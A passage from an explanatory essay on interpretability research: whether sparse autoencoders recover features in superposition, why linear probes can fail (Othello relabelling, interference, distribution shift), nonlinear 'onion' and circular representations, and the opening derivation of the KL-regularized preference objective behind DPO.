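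Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up for steering in *Steering LLMs?*. They chose a subtitle that responds directly to AxBench's, claiming that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for SAE entries that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They discarded rare tags and entries with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each entry.

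On several forums, the SAEs then performed about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but prompting still did better. Performance dropped only modestly when the researchers left out the filter for effect on the output. Their chosen entries steered better than random ones even under the old descriptions, so selection mattered as well as labelling.

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen tested their own topics, which were simpler and more popular, kept only the best-matching entries, and reused AxBench's figures for most of the other methods. They showed that many SAE entries have the effect one would expect from a good label, though not that a typical entry steers well. This makes AxBench's low score a poor measure of the dictionary. And since both studies used SAEs from the same public collection, Gemma Scope,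 the scores improved without any change in what the language model stores. A score that depends this much on the labels is weak evidence for or against superposition.

### A test with known features

None of these tests could show whether an SAE had found the model's features, because nobody has a list of them. Korznikov and colleagues ran a known-answer test by making artificial activations in which superposition was true by construction. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

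x = b1·c1·f1 + b2·c2·f2 + … + b3200·c3200·f3200

Here f1 is the direction of the first feature, b1 is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and c1 is its strength, which varies around 1. About 20 features were present at a time. Earlier tests of this kind typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes recovery much easier. SAEs for real models often have at least 32 times as many entries as dimensions, and Korznikov and colleagues matched that ratio.

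The researchers ran the test in two settings. In the simpler one, each feature was present in 0.625% of activations. In the more realistic one, frequencies ranged from about 6% down to about 3 in a million, because SAEs trained on real models also have a few common entries and a long tail of rare ones. The SAEs were given ideal settings, with exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active at a time. The researchers compared each true feature with the closest dictionary entry using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the simpler setting, for example, BatchTopK had a match above 0.8 for only 3 features.

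| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

JumpReLU sets any number below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka organizes its dictionary in a hierarchy. In the realistic setting, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a reasonable reconstruction. But one SAE found 43% of the features while others found 7%, a difference that could not be detected from reconstruction alone.

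These recovery rates supply the probability that the previous section's calculations had to assume. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that a model stores a particular feature in superposition, trains an SAE, and finds no matching entry. Suppose there would certainly be no match if the model did not store the feature. If the SAE design misses 92% of real features, the researcher's confidence should fall only to 79%. It should fall to 70% with TopK's miss rate in the realistic setting, and below 1% with TopK's miss rate in the simpler setting. The same failure can therefore be very weak or nearly decisive evidence, depending on the SAE and the data.

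A missing entry should also count for more if the feature is very common than if it is rare, because in the realistic setting the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. If they had recovered exactly the most common 8%, the cut-off would have been at features present in about 3% of activations. For TopK's 43%, it would have been at features present in about 1 in 1,100 activations. Harmful intent is presumably rare in the ordinary text the DeepMind team's SAEs were first trained on, which fits with the improvement after fine-tuning on chats.

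The loss explains much of this pattern. If a dictionary lacks a feature, the reconstruction is worse only on activations that contain it. The most common features in the realistic setting occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so including one of them reduced the average error about 20,000 times as much. Rarity can't explain the failures in the simpler setting, where all the features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded there because its strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions. They also cite older mathematical results that learning a sparse dictionary is computationally intractable in general, and that the data do not determine a unique answer without strong conditions.

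The artificial features occurred independently, whereas features in real activations are correlated, as "French" and "Paris" presumably are. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. That is plausible for correlations, but the artificial layer may be more crowded than a real one, which would make the artificial task harder in that respect.

Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. If 20 features are present at strength 1, a reading of an absent feature along its own direction will typically be off by 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then read higher than 1, the average reading for a feature that is present. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAEs had 73,728 entries, with about 160 active at a time in one case.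 If the model's own features matched those numbers and had random directions, the typical error would be 0.26, and only about 5 absent features would read above 1. But the researchers chose the figure of 160, and nobody knows how many features are really present at once.

TopK's advantage did not show up on real activations, where TopK SAEs with directions or encoders largely fixed at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard measures. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data, so 43% should not be taken as its recovery rate on a language model. The sounder lesson from the simplified data is that an SAE can miss most of the features even when superposition certainly holds and the settings are right.

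### When an SAE could succeed

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an ideally trained SAE to set aside the possibility that training is to blame for all of this. They assumed superposition, used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, and left out the biases and the sparsity penalty. Their formula for the best SAE gives a dictionary of exactly the true directions, but the feature activations it computes can still be badly wrong.

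In one example, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The readings along the three directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets the last to zero, so two of the three features go undetected. In another example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, while a third, with strength 0.5, has a dimension to itself. The SAE's readings are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so anyone interpreting the result would think the weakest feature was the strongest.

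These errors disappear when features are so rare that practically no activation contains more than one. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE then reads every feature correctly, and that no other solution does as well if the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are features. For less sparse features, they propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share, which improved results in their experiments.

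The simplifications limit how far the theory applies. It requires every two feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, so the theorems can't cover 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The theory also leaves out the sparsity penalty. Without that penalty, an SAE with four entries, pointing along two perpendicular axes and their opposites, would have a lower loss in the 120-degree example than the true directions, because it can rebuild every point in a plane exactly, whatever the features are. The formula therefore can't give the best SAE in that case. The theory is more useful for showing how readings can fail even when the directions are correct than for predicting how a real SAE will perform.

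It also matters that one can keep the concept and replace the encoder. *Sparse coding*, an older method, searches separately for the best description of each activation. Given a dictionary D, it looks for the values of z that minimize

‖x − D·z‖² + λ·(|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

This is the SAE's loss again, but a search over z has replaced the single pass through fixed weights.

In the first section's example of three directions at 120 degrees, when two features are each present at strength 1, both read at half strength. An SAE with the true directions would make the same error. Sparse coding with nonnegative values and a very small λ avoids this error. Because the three directions cancel, adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation unchanged, so many sets of values fit. The set with the smallest total is 1, 1 and 0, which is correct.

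For Cui and colleagues' strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, sparse coding would give 0.4, 0.2 and 0. That is still wrong, but it keeps the second feature, which the SAE lost. The decoder doesn't cause the remaining error, because both sets of strengths produce exactly the same activation and no method could tell them apart. So some of the SAE's failure in this example comes from its encoder, and the rest comes from too many features being present at once.

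Shi and colleagues point to known guarantees for this kind of search. With suitable directions, the number of dimensions it needs grows in proportion to the number of features present at once, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas a purely linear readout needs far more. Sparse coding is slower because it solves a new problem for every activation, and it still requires a learned dictionary. But it can help diagnose why an SAE failed. If sparse coding succeeded on the same activations with the same dictionary, the SAE's encoder would be at fault. If both failed, the cause would probably be something they share, which includes the dictionary, the penalty and the assumption of superposition itself.

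### Evidence about superposition itself

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed, without using an SAE, that superposition can happen in small networks. They chose the features, trained the networks to reproduce them, and looked directly at the resulting directions. Language models are trained to predict text instead, so the result shows that superposition is possible but isn't evidence about any particular large model.

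Later theory explains why training might favour superposition. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses nearly the same network, which compresses features into d dimensions and then rebuilds them, raising each output to an odd power m. There are many more features than dimensions, and each feature is present with probability p. The paper compares the best network's error with that of a network that always outputs zero. If the features' directions do not overlap, only d features fit, so the improvement is at most of order p·d. Overlap doesn't help if m is 1, which makes the network linear. But if m is 3 or more and p is no greater than 1/d^m, overlapping directions achieve an improvement of order p·d^m.

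With 10 dimensions and m = 3, that is a hundredfold advantage, up to a constant factor, provided that each feature appears in at most one in a thousand inputs. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds are further apart, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The result supports the rarity explanation, with the added requirement that the network be nonlinear. But it applies to the best possible network, which training may not find.

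Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. So a network might not be able to use as many overlapping features as one of its layers could store.

The usual argument for superposition in real language models is based on counting, and it makes superposition likely only for someone who already thinks that many of the things a model distinguishes have features of their own. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the model surely distinguishes more than 2,304 people, places, words and topics. If each has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap. But the model may have no separate feature for Paris and instead represent it as a combination of "city", "French" and "capital". A few hundred features at right angles could distinguish an enormous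 number of things in this way.

Researchers also point to *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as evidence for superposition, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Superposition would produce such neurons, and Elhage and colleagues proposed it partly to explain them. However, as Shi and colleagues explain, they can also arise when features are perpendicular to each other but not lined up with individual neurons. In the two-feature example from the first section, French and dog were perpendicular, yet both affected both numbers in the activation. Cui and colleagues cite work in which noise or the training penalty produced polysemantic neurons even without a shortage of dimensions.

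The successes of SAEs are about as hard to interpret as their failures. An SAE may produce a large dictionary full of readable entries, but the person who trains it chooses how many entries it has, and SAEs yield apparent features even on networks with random weights.

A more direct test would follow Shi and colleagues' definition. Researchers would need labelled examples of more properties than the layer has dimensions, far more than the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. Overlap alone wouldn't prove superposition, because more than 2,304 directions in 2,304 dimensions can't all be at right angles. They would also have to show that the properties vary independently, and that a single decoder can detect a property when the properties it overlaps with are absent. If properties beyond a certain number were always combinations of a smaller set at right angles, that would be strong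 evidence against superposition in that layer.

Another objection would remain even if SAEs improved. The hypothesis implies that directions overlap, but not which features should lie close together. Suppose a model stores the days of the week in order around a circle. Superposition could account for some overlap between seven directions in a plane, but not for their order, which the model might well use to work out which day comes three days after Friday. An SAE might provide seven readable entries and still omit how they are arranged, which is the most important fact about them.

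On a mild reading of this objection, the superposition hypothesis is incomplete, and a theory of how features are arranged could be added to it. On a stronger reading, the model has one two-dimensional feature, the position in the week, rather than seven features in superposition. If many supposed features turned out to be points on shared shapes like this, there would be fewer separate features, and the main reason for thinking that they outnumber the dimensions would be weaker. Korznikov and colleagues drew their 3,200 directions at random, so their test can't distinguish between the two readings.

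## Probes that fail and the linear representation hypothesis

Superposition is a claim about how features share a layer, and it is based on the assumption that features are directions. Researchers often check whether a feature is a direction by training a linear probe for it, but a poor score doesn't by itself show that the feature isn't one.

The name "linear representation hypothesis" is used for both a strong and a weak claim. The *strong* version holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, and the *weak* version holds that they represent some features this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit the distinction to a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith and note that the weak version is harder to test. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but a defender of the weak one can always reply that it never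 claimed to cover that feature (a later section asks when this reply is legitimate). Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature at a time, in a stated layer of a stated model, on a stated set of texts.

"Linear" is ambiguous too. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where features enter the activation as a sum of scaled vectors, from linear accessibility, where each feature can be read out with a single weighted sum. Papers often treat the two as the same. Lee and colleagues propose calling a feature linearly represented if a linear readout predicts it well enough, which Garg and colleagues would call accessibility.

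A linear probe tests whether a feature is linearly accessible in a given layer. If the probe fails despite plenty of data, that is good evidence that the feature, as labelled, is not. The failure doesn't show that the activation is not a sum of feature vectors, still less that features in general are not directions.

### Two features in one number

Suppose a layer consists of a single number x, which stores two on/off features that are never on together:

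x = 1·z1 + 2·z2

This is exactly a linear representation. The number is 0 when both features are off, 1 when feature 1 is on, and 2 when feature 2 is on.

With only one number to work with, a linear probe can do no more than pick a cut-off and decide which side counts as "on". For feature 1 no cut-off works, because the one value at which it is on lies between two values at which it is off. If the three cases are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 2/3, and a rule that ignores x and always answers "off" does just as well. A researcher who saw that score would probably think that the layer had no information about feature 1. But the non-linear readout

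max(x, 0) − 2·max(x − 1, 0)

gives 0, 1 and 0 in the three cases, which is perfect. Meanwhile a linear probe for feature 2, on the same layer, is right every time with a cut-off at 1.5.

The same problem can arise when the features don't lie along the same line and each has its own direction. For example, three features in a plane could have the vectors (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), again with at most one on at a time. Because (1, 1) is the exact average of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), any weighted sum of the coordinates has a value at (1, 1) equal to the average of its values at the other three points. That average can't be higher or lower than all three values, so no cut-off isolates the first feature.

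Both examples rely on vectors of unequal length. If the vectors had the same length and different directions, and only one feature was on at a time, a cut-off along the feature's own vector would always work. Real layers presumably have many features on at once, and then the cut-off can fail even if the lengths are equal.

### Interference

Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are present at a time. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions the layer needs if someone is to be able to read every feature back. The answer depends on the kind of reading:

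| How the features are read | Dimensions needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any method | k·log(m/k) is enough |
| One weighted sum per feature | at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k²·log m is enough |

The result for arbitrary methods comes from older work on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The bounds for weighted sums are new. With 3,200 features and 20 present at a time, as in the artificial test of SAEs, k·log(m/k) is about 100 and the lower bound for weighted sums is about 680. The theorems don't specify the constants, so only the growth with k is reliable.

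To see where the gap comes from, write b for the weights of the probe for feature 1. Applied to the activation, the probe gives

b·x = z1·(b·a1) + z2·(b·a2) + … + zm·(b·am)

Only the first term measures the probe's own feature. Every other term is *interference*, the probe's response to a different feature. If the probe's own feature is absent but ten others are present at strength 1 and each adds 0.1, the probe still reads 1. To guarantee an error below ε whichever features are present, each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is around √(log m / d), up to a constant. Keeping that below ε/k takes about k²·log m / ε² dimensions, which is where the square comes from.

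Choosing the vectors more cleverly doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues consider the table of overlaps between probes and features. Its rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed the number of dimensions. By a known theorem, a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So with too few dimensions, every sizeable group of features contains a pair that interfere noticeably. A counting argument then shows that some probe has at least 2k interfering features. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, so the probe will give a wrong reading on a text containing exactly those k.

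A non-linear decoder such as sparse coding can avoid this because it estimates all the features together, so it can identify an interfering feature and subtract its effect. A weighted sum can't do that. Adding a cut-off and an activation function such as ReLU doesn't solve the problem, since Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for on/off features that a probe only has to classify.

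However, these bounds require the probe to be right for every combination of k features, including the worst one. On a typical text, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. With random directions the typical error is about √(k/d), so keeping it at 0.25 takes 16k dimensions, which grows in proportion to k instead of k². The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary probes to score badly on average, but it does show that a probe can fail on particular combinations of features even in a layer that fits the linear formula perfectly.

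### Othello and the wrong labels

The best-known case of a misleading probe comes from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from about 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before.

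To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer. Their lowest error on a network with random weights was about 27%, so training the model had made little difference. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network, but only to about 25% on the random one. The team concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

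The comparison was careful. It included a null baseline, and the non-linear probes showed that the information was there. Editing the activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different board also changed the model's predictions to moves legal on the new board.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) went back to the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white.

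| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Empty, black, white | 98.7% |
| Linear | Empty, mine, theirs | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or theirs on white's turn, so its colour is the product s·t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of s and t equals their product. If all four combinations were equally common, the best linear cut-off would classify three of them correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

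The original experiment had therefore relied on an easily missed auxiliary assumption that the model represents the board as a spectator would, in terms of black and white. Since the players alternate turns and the rules treat both colours alike, "mine" and "theirs" are more convenient terms for predicting the next move. If the model stores the board in those terms, a linear probe for black and white should do badly whether or not the storage is linear. The probe's failure was therefore almost no evidence about whether the storage is linear.

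*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same effect of relabelling in a separately trained Othello model, where linear probes worked even when the model had only one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. Their result is stronger evidence that such models learn the board than that they store it linearly.

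Relabelling the feature also makes a hypothesis too easy to defend. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Someone with enough freedom to redefine the feature could turn almost any failed linear probe into a success.

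The Othello relabelling is convincing because it led to a further prediction that could have failed. If "mine" is a direction, adding that direction to the activations should make the model treat one of the opponent's discs as the current player's. Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 positions and counted the moves the model wrongly included or omitted. Relative to the altered board, the model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, slightly better than the 0.12 from earlier, more complicated edits. Using the "empty" direction to erase discs reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

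### Probes on new data

A probe can also work well on the data it was trained on and then fail elsewhere. This matters for safety, because a probe for lies or harmful intent is most useful on unlabelled text. The probe for harmful requests in the DeepMind experiment did generalize, scoring 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. But it is easy to construct a case where a probe for a perfectly linear feature fails on new data.

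Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let F be 1 if the statement sounds familiar and −1 if it does not. Suppose the model stores them at right angles:

x = T·(1, 0) + F·(0, 2)

If every true statement in the training data sounds familiar and no false one does, the probe is trained only on the points (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The weights (1, 2) separate them by the widest margin and give the reading T + 4F. Whenever truth and familiarity disagree, the sign of the reading follows familiarity. On new data where the two are unrelated, the probe is right half the time, although the weights (1, 0) would still separate true statements from false ones perfectly. A deception probe could fail in the same way if most of the lies in its training data were, say, role-play.

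The new texts may also shift the activations. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied Llama-3.1-8B's activations for weekday names in web text. The seven days form a ring in one plane of the activation space. Each day's position in that plane varied widely with the words before it, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the other six days into each excerpt and found that the preceding words mostly shifted all seven together. Subtracting this shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, and the days formed seven clean clusters. A readout confined to that plane, with cut-offs fitted in one context, would misread many days in another, even though their arrangement had hardly changed. A probe that used the whole activation might be able to correct for the shift.

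Researchers may be similarly tempted to blame the concept when steering fails. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, changes some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all, and it often works less well when the prompts change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each vector is the average difference in activations between paired prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the vector separated the two groups of prompts well. Braun concluded that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

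That may be right, but a linear feature could produce the same pattern. Suppose each difference is the sum of the feature's vector, of length 1, and a perpendicular vector of length 2 that comes from whatever else differs between the prompts. Each difference then has a cosine similarity of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the feature's vector. Using prompt pairs that differ less in other ways would raise the agreement without any change in the model. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the prompts gave vectors in different directions that worked about equally well, as one might expect if each vector had a component for the behaviour plus one specific to the prompts.

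Garg and colleagues' distinction suggests another way steering can fail. A steering vector taken from a probe follows the direction that reads a feature, which may differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The weights that read "cat" without interference are (1, −1), and those for "happy" are (0, 1). Adding the cat probe's weights to the activation raises the reading for "cat" by 2 but lowers the reading for "happy" by 1. Adding (1, 0) would raise "cat" by 1 and leave "happy" unchanged. Garg and colleagues prove that in larger spaces the two directions for a feature can be almost perpendicular.

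A probe can fail on new data for many reasons, and most of them are easier to check than the linear representation hypothesis.

| What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|
| The probe learned a property that went along with the label in training | Retrain it on data where the two vary independently |
| The model tracks a related property instead of the labelled one | Try other labels, then test them by intervening |
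| The new texts shift all the activations | Compare texts that differ only in the feature |
| The feature is in another layer or at another word | Probe there as well |
| The model does not compute the feature on these texts | See whether its behaviour depends on the feature |
| Other features interfere | Try a sparse or other non-linear decoder |
| The model does not represent the feature as a direction | Identify the structure it uses instead, and intervene on that |

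Only the last row counts against linear representation. The choice of layer alone can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of truthfulness, sycophancy and several other traits in a 28-layer model, in which both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. The Othello model may illustrate the case where there is nothing to find. Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate towards the end of a game, when the model often computed its legal moves before it had computed the whole board. They suggest that the model may have used a shortcut that didn't require an accurate board, though it may also have used a shortcut because an accurate board was hard to compute.

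### A code that uses size

Some of the clearest evidence against the strong hypothesis comes from very small networks. The idea behind it is familiar from decimal numbers, where the digits 3, 1 and 4 fit into the single number 3.14 because each digit has its own scale. To read them back, one takes the whole part, subtracts it, multiplies the rest by ten and repeats. The second digit is identified by its scale and has no separate direction.

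In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that some networks use a code like this. They trained recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and keep a running memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. Even the smallest network, with 48 units, got 95% of sequences exactly right. The researchers then tried to replace chosen symbols in a network's memory so that it would repeat an altered sequence. The table gives the success rates under three assumptions about how the memory works.

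| Assumed form of the memory | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate set of directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate set of directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same directions for all positions, at different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues call the size-based code an onion, because a decoder has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next. The informative result is that both linear methods failed in the small networks. The bottom row does not prove that a network uses an onion code, because size-based edits also worked in the large networks, where separate directions worked as well or better.

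On its own, that failure would be no better evidence than a failed probe, since the search for directions might not work in a small network. As a kind of known-answer test, the researchers trained equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input, and the search succeeded in these. This makes it much harder to blame the search for the failure in the original networks. The onion hypothesis also predicted that the sizes would matter, and when the researchers largely removed the scaling by position from their edits, the success rate in the 64-unit network fell from 87% to 21%.

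A standard non-linear probe also did badly on the small networks. It was set up to decode the whole sequence at once, whereas the network outputs one symbol, removes it and repeats the process. Anyone who relied on probes, linear or not, could have concluded that the network hadn't stored most of the sequence.

Whether the onion refutes linear representation depends on how linear representation is defined. Csordás and colleagues point out that the memory can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of symbol vectors. If "symbol b in position 2" counts as a feature, with its own vector, the memory satisfies the formula for linear representation, just as 3.14 is 1·3 + 0.1·1 + 0.01·4. But the memory is not linearly accessible, and not every feature has a direction to itself. The strong hypothesis, as people usually mean it, requires that every feature does, so the onion is a counterexample to it. The counterexample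 is narrow, because the larger networks learned separate directions and a code that must be read in order suits repeating a sequence much better than most of what a language model does.

### Circles

The other well-known counterexample comes from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar entries in SAE dictionaries and examined the part of the activation each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's reconstructions were arranged in a circle by day of the week, and another's by month.

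Linear probes would never have revealed that the days form a circle. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a weighted sum along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days. A cut-off at 0.8 isolates Monday, and the same method works for every other day, so all seven probes would score 100%. The success of a linear probe is therefore weak evidence for the strong hypothesis. Probes can also succeed on random features, a separate problem that a later section covers.

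Engels and colleagues needed to distinguish a real two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if it mixes separate cases, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions. A circle meets neither condition. Knowing one of its coordinates leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the two coordinates depend on each other.

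The team then tested whether models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In the activation for "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. They also placed the point where no day lies, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

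This result contradicts only part of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues reject the requirement that each feature's contribution to the activation be one-dimensional. They say that their circles are still linear in the sense that they lie in a plane, and that the activation may still be a sum of contributions from different features. They propose a version of superposition in which each contribution can lie in a small subspace.

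*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle, where two days would be two-sevenths of a turn. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Inserting the relevant part of the layer 18 activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Inserting activations from the months question into an ordinary sum tended to make it answer "14", and it never named a month. The circle did not appear at the last word of the question, where the model gives its answer, until layers 22 to 25, after it had done the addition.

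This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the activation for the name of the day or month in the question. The circle can supply the starting day even if the model doesn't calculate with it. But the result shows that a model can have a structure without computing with it. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it.

Gupta and colleagues questioned whether the weekday circle is a circle. If it were, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases like "very late" push a day towards the next one. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shift was at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also tested sentences like "The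 train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle, up to halfway to a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between the days either. The activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

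If they are right, the weekdays are a weaker counterexample than they seemed in 2024. Seven separate states are easy to describe as seven on/off features, each with its own vector and exactly one on at a time. A strict reading of Engels and colleagues' definition would even count seven isolated points as reducible, because a line through any two contains two-sevenths of the cases. Describing the days as seven features still leaves out their order. Gupta and colleagues don't dismiss the order, but they cite work suggesting that it can come from correlations in the training text, in which case the model may not use it for anything.

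Numbers now look like the better case. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents a sum as a set of angles, with periods such as 5, 10 and 20. With period 10, the angle gives the last digit, so 4 and 14 point the same way. For each period, a group of neurons adds arrows within one plane until they point to the answer. This requires both of the plane's dimensions. Switching off the 28 such neurons the researchers identified in layer 18 cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, other teams have reported spiral-shaped number representations in several models.

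### What interventions add

A failed probe shows only that one readout did not work for one set of labels. The studies of onions and circles each proposed a specific alternative to a single direction, and predicted that changing the size in the onion or the angle on the circle would affect the model's behavior. These predictions would probably have failed if the model stored its features in some quite different way, so their success has a likelihood ratio well above 1 in favor of the proposed structures.

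Interventions can also test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, which a probe alone cannot show. On the weekday ring, for example, a probe could detect the small shifts for time of day, but steering the activation along the ring didn't change the model's estimate of the hour.

Experiments that edit the network also rest on auxiliary assumptions. An edit can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, so its effect may reveal little about how the network normally works. When Feucht and colleagues set the angles to those of a different sum, they also had to make this signal ten times as strong as usual to steer the model's answers. They suggest that the signal alone may not fully override later computation. Gupta and colleagues compared their edits with random pushes of the same size. The random pushes had almost no effect on the predicted hour, so disturbance alone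 does not explain the large changes their edits produced.

The result also depends on which layer is edited. An earlier 2026 study by Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations around the weekday ring at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and the model's predictions changed smoothly from one day to the next, which looked like evidence for a continuous circle. When Gupta and colleagues did the same at layer 2, the predictions barely changed near each day and jumped in between. They argue that a late edit passes almost directly into the output, so predictions change smoothly whether or not the model treats the points between days as meaningful, while an early edit leaves more layers to respond to the difference.

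## DPO's shortfalls and KL-regularized preference learning

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so it is hard to say exactly what an SAE or a probe has missed. Preference learning is easier to check. The KL-regularized objective has an exact optimum, which in small cases one can calculate and compare with the policy that DPO finds. If the two differ, DPO or its data is at fault. If they agree and the policy is still bad, the objective is at fault.

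### From the objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the policy produces. Now define another distribution,

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives

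J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So π_opt is the optimum, provided the model can represent it.

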